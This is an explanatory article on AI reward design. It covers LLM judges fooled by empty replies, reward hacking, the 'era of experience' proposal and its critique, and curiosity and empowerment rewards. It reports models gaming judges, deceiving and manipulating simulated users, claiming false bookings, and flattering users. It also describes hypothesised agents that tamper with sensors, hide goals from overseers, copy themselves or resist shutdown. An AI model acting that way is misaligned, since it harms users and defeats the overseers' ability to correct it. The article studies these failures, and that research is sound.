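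*Rubrics as Rewards*, a 2026 system that Gupta and Joshi discuss, uses rubrics to train models in areas where there is no simple way to check answers. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, a model scored 35.9 after training on rubrics written using reference answers, and 32.0 when the rubrics were written without them.

Gupta and Joshi report that a judge with a checklist, which breaks a judgement into smaller questions, trained better policies than specialised reward models did, even though it was less accurate on a standard test. A checklist makes the judge's opinion more specific, but the reward is still not grounded.

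### Replies with no content

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that language models acting as judges often accept replies that contain no answer. They had the judges grade ten such replies, including a blank space, a colon, "Solution" and "Thought process:", on five sets of questions. This was easier than grading an essay because the judges saw the correct answer and only had to decide whether the reply matched it.

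The table shows how often each judge accepted these replies. The worst case is the highest acceptance rate for any one reply on any one set of questions.

| Judge | Average, % | Worst case, % |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the problem. On 500 normal answers, Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts closely matched those of human graders, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

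Zhao, Liu and colleagues were training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, when the model's replies suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. This led them to discover the weakness. They gave the trained model 5,000 new questions, and it answered 94.26% of them with just the words "Thought Process:" and most of the rest with similar openings. The judge marked about 90% of the model's replies correct.

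The researchers suspect that large judges sometimes solve the question themselves and compare their own solution with the reference answer, ignoring the reply. In support of this, removing the question from the judge's instructions cut Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate for the empty phrases from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. An essay judge has no reference answer, so it can't make this particular mistake, but it also has less to check a reply against.

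### Empty replies that took over training

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, measured how often a model finds such replies without hints. They trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on 500 mathematics problems. The judge, Qwen3-30B, again had the correct answers. They ran the training ten times and counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong replies out of 8,000.

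Five of the ten runs collapsed, as did three of ten runs on GSM8K. Across both sets, 88% of the wrong replies that the judge accepted were empty.

The small model rarely solved a problem, so an empty reply could easily receive a higher reward than a real attempt. A 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems and exploited the judge less; the judge accepted 96, 164 and 191 errors in its three runs. Replacing the judge with a specialised verifier did not help the small model. All five runs collapsed because the verifier hallucinated answers at the end of unfinished solutions and approved them.

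### Which repairs held

Hiding the question from the judge works well for arithmetic, but Zhao, Liu and colleagues found that on a set of open-ended questions, Qwen2.5-72B still accepted empty phrases 50.1% of the time, down from 62.3%. To judge an essay, the model needs the question to know what the writer was asked to do.

Having the judge reason step by step and vote over five verdicts gave mixed results. The acceptance rate fell from 51.4% to 5.3% on questions from many subjects, but rose from 87.6% to 95.5% on GSM8K.

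Training the judge on examples of the problem worked better. Zhao, Liu and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these openings as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the ten empty phrases only 0.1% of the time on average, and still agreed with human graders on normal answers. However, they did not test the judge as a source of reward in training.

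Li and colleagues ran that test with a similar repair. They looked for short phrases that judges were likely to produce and that could turn a "no" into a "yes". Even "Okay," worked on many questions. They then trained Qwen3-30B to reject such phrases and repeated the experiment. None of the ten runs collapsed, and the average number of accepted errors fell from 655 to 42. In two runs, however, replies still shrank to an average of under 30 words by the end.

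The repair worked in these experiments, but a different model might find another weakness. Gupta and Joshi note that phrases from a new search still fooled some repaired judges 8.75 to 31% of the time. Adding more judges may help less than expected, because judges make similar mistakes. In another study they describe, a panel of nine leading models was equivalent to only about two independent votes.

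### Policies that also fooled the stronger judge

Replies that exploit a judge can be harder for a person to spot than empty ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of tasks without checkable answers in which researchers trained models against one judge and evaluated them with a stronger one. Models exploited judges of every size that did not reason step by step. Models trained against reasoning judges appeared to do much better, and one reached an 89.6% win rate on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a test that also uses a model as judge. But these models had learned to write replies that the stronger judge also overrated.

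Engineers often look for reward hacking by checking whether a second judge's scores fall while the training reward rises. This check doesn't work if both judges have the same weakness, because both scores rise and the run looks like a success.

Another study in the survey planted eight known biases in judges to see whether models would exploit them during training. The models exploited six, after 68 to 478 steps, and never found the other two. Biases that had less to do with the task took longer to find. An auditing agent flagged all six affected runs without seeing the judge, which suggests that reading a model's outputs can reveal problems that the scores don't show. Natural biases may be harder to recognise than these planted ones.

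### When the criteria are wrong

A judge can misapply a good rubric. In the chest-pain example, it might give 5 points to a reply that mentions an ambulance but never tells the person to call one. The rubric can also leave out something important. If no criterion covers dangerous advice, a reply could tell the person to take a harmful dose of a drug and still earn full marks, even if the judge applies the rubric correctly.

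In a medical study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model trained with a weak judge increasingly exploited the judge's mistakes. Among the criteria the model newly got credit for, the share it had not actually met rose from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge.

Even with the strong judge, the rubrics were still flawed. Other language models that compared replies without a rubric preferred the original model's reply to the trained model's on 78.4% of prompts. Training had apparently taught the model to meet the listed criteria at the expense of qualities the rubrics left out. These other judges could have had their own biases, and Gupta and Joshi list this study among those based on a single run or a single pairing of model and judge. Still, a preference this strong is hard to explain if meeting the criteria had made the replies better overall.

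Missing criteria don't always do this much harm. In another experiment from the survey, incomplete rubrics lowered performance only gradually, while rubrics that rewarded the opposite of what the researchers wanted cut the score from 23.4 to 2.9. The damage probably depends on whether a model can earn more points by neglecting the missing criteria. For example, a rubric for medical advice that omits politeness may do little harm, but one that rewards detail and omits accuracy encourages long, confident answers that are wrong, because the model earns points for the added detail and loses none for the errors.

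### How much still comes from people

Self-rewarding reduces the number of human ratings needed, but the original system still used them. Yuan and colleagues started with 3,200 human-written examples of requests and replies. They also used 1,630 example evaluations written by a model, selected because their scores agreed with human rankings.

No human rates the new replies during training, but people also wrote the scoring instruction, and its wording strongly affected how well the judge's scores matched human preferences. Before any special training, the judge agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs when it used the instruction that awards points one at a time. With another five-point instruction, which described levels of quality instead, it agreed on only 26.6%.

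*LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey of methods that use language models as graders, says the judges score outputs against "human-defined criteria". A general grading instruction resembles the rules of a game, while a rubric written for a single question is closer to an answer key. Even if a model writes the rubric, it learned what makes a reply clear or helpful from human text, which may or may not pass on human judgement.

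## The "era of experience" proposal, where measurements of the world are the reward

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton propose rewarding an AI for the measured effects of its answers. They would reward a health assistant when the user's resting heart rate improves, and a language tutor when the pupil does well in an exam. They call the usual practice "prejudgement" because an expert decides whether an answer is good without seeing its consequences. Health advice scored with a rubric, for example, is judged before anyone has followed it.

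Silver led the work on AlphaZero, and Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. Their paper proposes a research programme and reports no new experiments.

### What could serve as a reward

Silver and Sutton list dozens of quantities that an agent could learn from, including profit, energy use, crop yields, exam results and likes. An agent working on global warming could use measured carbon dioxide levels. One looking for a stronger material could use the tensile strength that a simulator computes.

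People can also provide measurements. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, while an expert who has only read the recipe can predict whether it will be. Both are human opinions, but the first depends on the actual cake, so Silver and Sutton count it as grounded. They point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, even though much of that experience involves people. Their proposal therefore removes human predictions from the reward but still allows human reactions.

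The agent would keep learning for months or years, so it could take steps that bring no immediate benefit. It would also learn a model of how the world responds to its actions. Before recommending a gym or a health podcast, for example, it could predict how each would affect the user's sleep and heart rate.

Rewarding an agent for a single measurement, such as profit, might be enough to make it very capable, since making a profit in a complicated world takes many different skills. But people couldn't direct that agent towards anything else, so Silver and Sutton want a reward that changes with the user's goal.

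### Two nested optimisations

They suggest a neural network that takes in the agent's dealings with the user and the world and produces one number, the reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The user occasionally says how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network. Silver and Sutton call the arrangement "bi-level optimisation" but don't write it out. In its simplest form, the network is a weighted sum of n measurements, x₁ to xₙ:

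R_w = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The two levels are then:

- Inner level: π_w = the policy π that maximises the expected value of R_w
- Outer level: w* = the weights w that maximise the expected value of U(π_w)

U(π_w) is the user's satisfaction with the agent trained with the weights w. Because the inner level learns continuously from sensors and the outer level needs only an occasional rating, Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human data to support a large amount of learning.

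Suppose a user asks the assistant to "improve my fitness". The numbers in this example are invented. The reward starts with a weight of 1 on each of three measurements: the drop in resting heart rate in beats per minute, the extra hours of sleep per night and the extra thousands of steps per day. The assistant considers two plans.

| Plan | Fall in heart rate | Extra sleep | Extra steps (thousands) | Reward with weights 1, 1, 1 | Reward with weights 1, 3, 1 |
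|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long walks late at night | 2 | −1 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Shorter walks and an earlier bedtime | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 |

With equal weights, the assistant recommends the late walks. After a month the user is exhausted and rates the assistant 4 out of 10. The outer level then raises the weight on sleep to 3. The assistant switches to the second plan, and the rating rises to 8.

People supplied only the goal, two ratings and the choice of sensors. No one had to write an exercise programme or tell the assistant which plan was better.

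### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver has since left DeepMind to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that intends to build a "superlearner". Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, Europe's largest seed investment, at a $5 billion valuation. By September it had hired six people with the title of cofounder, four of them Silver's former colleagues at DeepMind. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its Nvidia chips, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*.

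In *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?*, FutureSearch found no paper, demonstration or benchmark score from the company, and guesses that the first of these will appear in early 2028.

The company's plan also seems to differ from the paper. Sequoia's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by one of the company's investors, promises a system with "No pre-training. No imitation", which learns in "a world built to teach it". The paper does not require this, and one of its main examples, AlphaProof, started from human proofs. Without pretraining, the agent has to reach its first successes by chance, as AlphaZero did. A world built for teaching is presumably a simulation, so its designers have to decide what earns a reward. FutureSearch notes that Silver has been guarded about what the simulations are.

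### How an agent could raise each measurement

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most powerful future systems will be reinforcement learning agents. But he argues that their scheme for directing such agents would fail and produce an AI indifferent to whether people live or die.

He first considers each measurement on its own. If the reward is the step count on a wearable tracker, an agent could fasten the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward is hours of sleep, the agent could drug the user. An agent rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner, or spend five years acquiring money in case that helps raise the score. A sufficiently powerful agent could force the user to exercise indefinitely and prevent anyone from switching it off.

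Adding two of these plans to the fitness example, again with invented numbers, shows what the agent would prefer.

| Plan | Fall in heart rate | Extra sleep | Extra steps (thousands) | Reward with weights 1, 1, 1 | Reward with weights 1, 3, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker on a paint shaker | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Strong sedative every night | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 9 |

The paint shaker scores higher than both honest plans under either set of weights. The sedative was a poor choice under the original weights. Raising the weight on sleep was a sensible response to the user's complaint of tiredness, but it means the sedative, a harmful plan, now scores 9 against 8 for an earlier bedtime.

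It is well established that agents exploit measurements, as the boat in CoastRunners did with a game score. The extreme versions are thought experiments, and they depend on what the agent can do. An assistant that only sends messages can't pick up a tracker, but it could suggest that the user shake it.

### Choosing among bad rewards

The natural reply is that a user whose tracker is on a paint shaker would be dissatisfied, so the outer level would change the weights. Byrnes argues that a clever method for choosing weights is no help if every possible combination leads a powerful agent to do something dangerous. His example is a system that sets weights on 100 measurements, from body mass index to company profits.

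The logic is sound, so the argument depends on whether every combination is bad. Byrnes supports this claim with examples, and he challenges Silver and Sutton to write down a reward function, promising to explain how an agent could exploit it. The burden of proof does belong to Silver and Sutton, but none of this proves that all reward functions fail, and Byrnes thinks a good one probably exists. He expects it to resemble whatever in the human brain makes kindness rewarding for its own sake, which nobody yet knows how to write as code.

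His argument is also strongest when the reward uses a fixed list of measurements, but a neural network could compute something much more complicated than a weighted sum. Byrnes answers that putting a learning algorithm inside the reward function changes how an agent exploits it but doesn't prevent the exploitation, because the algorithm also needs training data and a definition of success. A network that receives only the tracker's readings can't determine where the tracker is, however complicated its calculations.

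A reward limited to the near future might be safer. An agent asked to improve someone's fitness over the next hour has little reason to seize control of anything. But Byrnes points out that this limit gives up long-term planning, one of the proposal's main attractions. Researchers at DeepMind have worked on a technique called MONA that discourages long-term strategies people can't understand, but Silver and Sutton hope for agents that find such strategies.

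### When satisfaction is the target

User satisfaction, at the outer level, is also a measurement, and an agent can raise it by flattering, deceiving or threatening the user as well as by being useful. Byrnes similarly points out that an agent rewarded for reducing signs of distress could alter the people who show them. Forcing people to press the approval button would be a form of reward tampering.

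Silver's case for the outer level depends on those same signals. In a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes, he discusses the thought experiment of an AI that is told to make paperclips and covers the world with them. He says a system whose overall goal was human well-being would detect the distress this caused and change what it was optimising. He adds that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remains.

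Silver and Sutton make a similar claim. They compare the process to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when someone games the system, and admit that neither process guarantees perfect alignment. They also expect agents to adapt when they notice that their behaviour worries people. No experiment supports these arguments either. The arguments work if distress remains a reliable sign that something is wrong, but Byrnes objects that rewarding an agent for the absence of distress makes distress a less reliable sign.

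### When correction stops working

Engineers already correct reward functions by trial and error. They train an agent, look at what it does, and if they don't like it, they switch it off, change the reward and try again. Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop" and expects it to keep working for some time. In a comment below his critique, he predicted that this loop would fix the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model without any new ideas.

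He thinks the loop will eventually fail because skilled planning includes preparing for obstacles. Someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. An agent that plans equally well and expects its programmers to change its goals will prepare for that too, perhaps by behaving well while they are watching or by copying itself somewhere they can't reach. Until then, each correction makes the product better and more profitable, so developers would get no warning from its commercial performance.

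Correction could also come too late because many agents choose plans using a learned estimate of future reward, and the true reward arrives only after they act. If the estimate is wrong about an ordinary plan, the agent receives a low reward and learns. There may be no next attempt if the estimate is wrong about a plan to escape or to rewrite the reward function.

Byrnes predicts this part without demonstrating it. The prediction is weakest on timing, because Byrnes assumes that an agent becomes able to hide unwanted goals before engineers have removed them. Clumsier agents would presumably try first and get caught. Byrnes expects engineers to then train away the visible signs and believe they have solved the problem.

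Silver and Sutton suggest that the physical world would slow AI progress. A new drug still needs trials that take months or years, however quickly an AI designs it, and this delay may give people time to react. But it wouldn't slow an agent that learns in a simulation, which seems to be what Ineffable is planning. Silver and Sutton also concede that agents acting alone over long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

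Sutton replied to Byrnes on X and has also addressed such fears in a talk. He noted that the threatening AIs "don't even exist yet" and asked whether people were projecting their fear of outsiders onto them. Byrnes responds that in his own paper, Sutton reasons about future agents' algorithms to predict what they will be able to do, and that the same reasoning can be applied to their goals. This seems right, but it shows only that the question about goals is worth asking, not that Byrnes has answered it correctly.

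### Training on users' approval

The claim about satisfaction is easier to test experimentally than the claim about escape. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on approval from users simulated by another language model. The simulated users wanted things such as emotional support, advice or help with a booking.

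The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. In the booking task, they claimed to have made reservations after the booking system reported an error. A model acting as a therapist urged a fictional taxi driver recovering from methamphetamine addiction to take the drug to get through his week.

In one set of runs, only 2% of the simulated users responded well to manipulation. The models learned to recognise these users and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. This would be hard to detect from average satisfaction. As a made-up example, suppose every user gives a rating of 7 without manipulation, and manipulation raises a vulnerable user's rating to 9. The overall average would rise by 0.04, and an outer level that used only the average would count this as a slight improvement.

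The researchers tried adding ordinary safety training and, separately, using a language model to remove harmful replies from the training data. Both fixes helped in some settings, but in others they led to manipulation that was harder to detect.

The experiment shows that a model can learn in training to find users who reward bad behaviour, if they exist, and that it doesn't need to be very capable to exploit them. This supports this step of Byrnes's argument, at least for manipulation through conversation. The experiment can't show how common such people are, because the researchers designed some of the simulated users to reward bad behaviour.

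Real people also tend to prefer flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a flattering version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. Their ratings measured a real consequence of the conversation, as a report on a cake does, but their immediate feeling was a poor guide to whether the conversation had helped.

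### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem in a released product. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that the model praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also made other changes at the same time, including to the model's memory and training data, and thinks several of the changes may have contributed. The case is therefore weaker evidence about ratings than a controlled experiment would be.

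Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and people in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the model anyway. One of the checks was users' approval, the same measurement that had helped to cause the problem.

The correction took only days, which supports Silver and Sutton's belief that people can repair a faulty reward. But it came from users complaining in public and engineers deciding to act, and more thumbs-up ratings would not have produced it.

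### Sales, votes and likes

Profits and likes, also on Silver and Sutton's list, depend on what people do rather than what they say they feel. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models to compete for simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each task, a model wrote competing versions and a language model playing audience members chose between them. Training favoured the winners. Another language model then checked for misbehaviour.

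| Task | Competitive gain | Change in misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Winning votes | 4.9% more vote share | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Attracting likes | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour |

The models did this despite instructions to stay truthful. The percentages are relative, so disinformation in the posts almost tripled but may still have been rare. The simulated audiences also judged each text on its own, whereas real customers return products that don't match the description. A reward that included returns would discourage some of the lies.

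That repair follows Silver and Sutton's idea of measuring more of the consequences, but it helps only with claims that customers eventually check. A buyer notices when a coat isn't waterproof, but may never find out that the wool came from somewhere other than advertised.

### Rewards from forecasts

In all these experiments, the agent earned its reward by affecting the people who provided it, whereas a forecaster's reward depends on events it usually can't affect. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter language model to estimate the probability of real events. The training used about 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, where people bet on events, and roughly 100,000 more that a program had generated.

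For each question, the model read news headlines from before the event and gave a probability, p. The researchers graded this forecast with the Brier score, (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, so the reward was the negative of the score. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

This rule rewards honesty. If the true probability is q, the expected score is:

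q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is zero only when p equals q, and the second doesn't depend on the model's output, so a model can't improve its average score by exaggerating or hedging.

The trained model was about as accurate as OpenAI's much larger o1, with a Brier score of about 0.19 when the researchers combined seven forecasts per question. Answering 0.5 every time would score 0.25. The model was also better calibrated than o1, meaning that events it gave a 70% chance happened closer to 70% of the time. In a simulation of betting on Polymarket, its forecasts earned a return of more than 10%, though a simulation can't fully account for how real bets move prices. o1 dates from 2024, so newer models may do better without this training.

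The model couldn't influence the outcomes because they had already happened. It could still have exploited the training, so the researchers added penalties for gibberish, answers in other languages and missing reasoning. A headline accidentally included from after the event would also reveal the answer.

The protection is weaker for forecasts. If a bank's customers trust a model that predicts a run on the bank, they may withdraw their money and make the prediction true. An agent that can also act could make its prediction true more directly, for example by attacking a website it predicted would fail, and earn the reward for being right.

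### What delay and chance cost

A forecast about next year's election can't be scored until the election happens. Turtel and colleagues avoided this wait by using events that had already happened but weren't covered in the model's training data. This limits the supply of questions, because newer models are usually trained on more recent text, and it may explain why the team needed so many generated questions. The method also favours questions that resolve quickly. Training a model this way to forecast a policy's effects over 30 years would still require waiting for most of those years to pass.

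The other drawback is that chance affects the scores, so it takes many questions to identify the better forecaster, whereas a proof checker can tell a valid proof from an invalid one in one attempt. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and one forecaster says 0.7 while another says 0.6. If the event happens, the first scores 0.07 better. If it doesn't, the first scores 0.13 worse, even though its forecast was exactly right. On average, the first leads by only 0.01 per question. It would take about 340 independent questions like this one for that lead to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from luck.

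The researchers also left out GRPO's division by the spread of the scores, so large errors count for more. With the division, a group of nearly identical forecasts would have had as much influence as one that ranged from 0.1 to 0.9.

People still write the questions and the rules for settling them, and a vague question can leave the outcome open to dispute. The reward also depends only on whether a forecast was accurate, so a model gets the same reward for correctly predicting a famine as for correctly predicting a good harvest. A fitness assistant could use such training to predict how a plan would affect someone's sleep, but it would need another source of information about how much sleep matters.

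## Curiosity, where the reward is for what is new or learnable

All the rewards described so far depend on a task, such as winning a game or improving someone's fitness. An agent earns an *intrinsic reward* for encountering something new or for getting better at predicting what it sees, regardless of any task. Researchers have worked on such rewards since about 1990 and have tested many of them in video games where points are rare.

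### A reward for wrong predictions

Suppose an agent in a maze sees an image, takes a step and sees another image. A neural network tries to predict what the agent will see next. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) used the network's error as the reward:

r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here s′ is the new situation, and φ(s′) is a list of numbers, called features, that summarises it. φ̂(s′) is the network's prediction of that list, and η is a constant that scales the reward. If the features are (1, 3) and the prediction was (1, 1), the squared distance is 4, so with η = 1 the reward is 2. The network keeps learning from what the agent sees, so familiar places become predictable and give little reward, while new ones give more.

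The network predicts features instead of pixels because nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move in a breeze, and an agent rewarded for pixel errors could watch the leaves indefinitely. To learn the features, Pathak and colleagues trained another network to infer from two successive images which action the agent had taken between them. The leaves' movement doesn't help with this, so the features tend to leave it out. When the researchers replaced 40% of the agent's view with random noise, the agent still learned to reach its goal, while a version that predicted pixels struggled.

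### Playing games without the score

An agent rewarded only for its prediction errors got through more than 30% of the first level of Super Mario Bros. It learned to dodge and kill enemies without being directly rewarded for either. Pathak and colleagues suggest that dying early kept the agent in parts of the level it could already predict, where it got little reward. The agent did not get past a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross.

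*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested the same kind of reward in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents received neither the score nor a signal that a game had ended. The better version scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. An agent trained on many more parallel copies of Super Mario Bros. discovered 11 levels of the game. When agents trained with this reward controlled both players in Pong, the rallies became so long that the game software malfunctioned.

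Beating a random player is a weak test, but some scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the score itself. Burda and colleagues think this is partly because designers arrange games so that a player who makes progress keeps seeing new things. In Breakout, for example, each brick the ball destroys earns points and also leaves a less familiar pattern of bricks. In games where exploring had little to do with scoring, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the agents could do worse than random play. The results are therefore evidence about game design as well as curiosity.

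Montezuma's Revenge was a much harder test because its points can be hundreds of steps apart. Several of the same researchers used a different prediction problem for this game in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018). They kept one neural network's random parameters fixed and trained a second network to predict its output for each image. The predictions are poor for unfamiliar images, so the error measures novelty. One agent rewarded only for novelty found 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Agents rewarded for both novelty and points averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human player and 2,497 for agents rewarded only for points.

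Once an agent had collected all the points it could get reliably, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull that could kill it. The researchers suggest that dangerous situations stay novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

### The noisy television

Television static never becomes predictable, so an agent rewarded for prediction errors can earn reward forever by watching it and has no reason to explore anything else. Researchers call this the *noisy television problem*. Pathak's features remove static that the agent can't affect, but they may not help if the agent can change what is on the screen with a remote control.

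Burda and colleagues tested this by putting a television in a maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Without the television, agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while agents also rewarded for prediction errors usually learned to reach it every time. With the television, these agents learned much more slowly, although some runs eventually succeeded.

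The problem can also arise without a television. In the experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting what it would see next ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because it could never be sure which room its next step would leave it in. Its average score was 400.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a reward for prediction error in 1990 and a remedy in 1991. As Schmidhuber (2008) explains in *Driven by Compression Progress*, the remedy is to reward improvements in the predictions instead of errors. This is called *learning progress*. If E is the model's error in each round, the reward in round t is:

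r_t = E_{t−1} − E_t

Suppose an agent can watch either a series of coin tosses or a light that keeps repeating the pattern red, red, green. Before each observation, its model assigns a probability to each possible outcome. The error is the squared difference between 1 and the probability it gave the actual outcome. For the coin, that probability is always 0.5, so the error is always 0.25. For the light, suppose the probability rises over five rounds from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.

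| Round | Coin: reward for error | Light: reward for error | Coin: reward for progress | Light: reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.25 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.25 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error earns more from the coin and never has a reason to leave it. If the agent is rewarded for learning progress instead, it earns more from the light until it has learned the pattern, and then it earns nothing from either. It would also earn nothing in a dark room, because there is nothing there to learn.

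Agents can also learn where to expect progress. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, imagines red boxes that each contain a new, learnable pattern and blue boxes that contain only noise. The agent has to learn the simple rule of opening the next red box. Absolute Zero's reward for moderately difficult puzzles has a similar aim.

### Measuring progress

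Learning progress is harder to measure than error, because it requires comparing the current model with an earlier one. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody knew a practical way to do this. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), Hou, An and Du train a second network to estimate how large the model's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is that estimate minus the current error, with both on a logarithmic scale.

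A test of this reward used a simulated car in a valley and measured what share of the car's possible positions and speeds each agent visited. In a noisy version, an extra action froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers.

| Reward | Share visited without noise, % | Share visited with noise, % |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2 | 61.0 |
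| Error in predicting a random network | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Pathak's prediction error | 90.9 | 12.8 |

The learning-progress method was least affected by noise, but two of the other methods explored more when there was no noise. Its lead over the disagreement method in the noisy version is uncertain because there were only five runs and the results varied widely.

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, prove when a reward for progress can be trusted. If the same fixed test measures the error every time, the rewards add up to the error at the start minus the error at the end:

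r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T = E₀ − E_T

An agent therefore can't keep earning reward without improving, and it can earn only a limited amount from noise. Suppose its model begins by giving heads a probability of 0.9 on a fair coin, for an average squared error of 0.41. Learning that the probability is 0.5 lowers the error to 0.25, so the agent can earn 0.16 from the coin and nothing after that.

The proof depends on the agent losing reward when its predictions get worse. Otherwise, it can forget the light's pattern and learn it again, earning 0.25 each time. The agent also mustn't choose the data used to measure its progress. In one of Mittal and Gupta's experiments, measuring progress on the model's own training data overstated the true improvement by a factor of about 40.

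Another experiment used different rewards to select a model's training puzzles from 24 learnable types and 8 types of pure noise. With the reward for error, 50% of training went to noise, compared with 22% with the reward for progress. Accuracy on the learnable puzzles was 33.8% with the reward for error and 38.7% with the reward for progress. Choosing puzzles at random gave 37.6%, so most of the advantage of rewarding progress over rewarding error came from avoiding the harm of rewarding error.

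The fixed test also reintroduces a human decision, because whoever chooses its contents decides which parts of the world the agent should learn to predict.

### Keeping many outcomes within reach

*Empowerment* is a reward for being in a position to bring about many different outcomes. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) credits the idea to Klyubin and colleagues (2005) and defines the empowerment of a situation s as:

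E(s) = max I(a; s′ | s)

Here a is a sequence of actions and s′ is the situation that follows it. Their mutual information, I, measures in bits how much the choice of actions determines the result. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

If every action has a predictable result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of situations the agent can reach in the time allowed. A hall with eight doors to different rooms gives 3 bits, and a corridor with two gives 1. If each of the eight doors instead led to a room picked at random, the choice of door would make no difference and empowerment would be zero. For the same reason, a television that changes channels at random adds nothing to the agent's empowerment.

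The agent doesn't have to use any of its options. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the agent could stay in a small area where it can switch between many situations. For example, ten light switches have 1,024 combinations, so an agent with time to set them all would have 10 bits of empowerment without leaving the room.

In a powerful agent, this reward would favour gaining and keeping power. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that the idea was meant to unify drives such as accumulating money, becoming the leader of a gang and staying healthy. Money, passwords and influence over people all increase the number of outcomes an agent can bring about. An agent that is switched off can't bring about any, so the reward would also favour preventing a shutdown. The agent wouldn't need a harmful goal to behave this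 way, because the reward measures only how many outcomes it can bring about. This behaviour is inferred from the definition, and no experiment with a powerful agent has tested it.

One possible response is to measure people's empowerment instead. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) does this for a person who shares an environment with a robot. Rewarding the robot for the person's empowerment would encourage it to leave the person's options open. But the formula doesn't include the person's goals, so an extra option counts even if the person has no use for it.

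### Curiosity in language models

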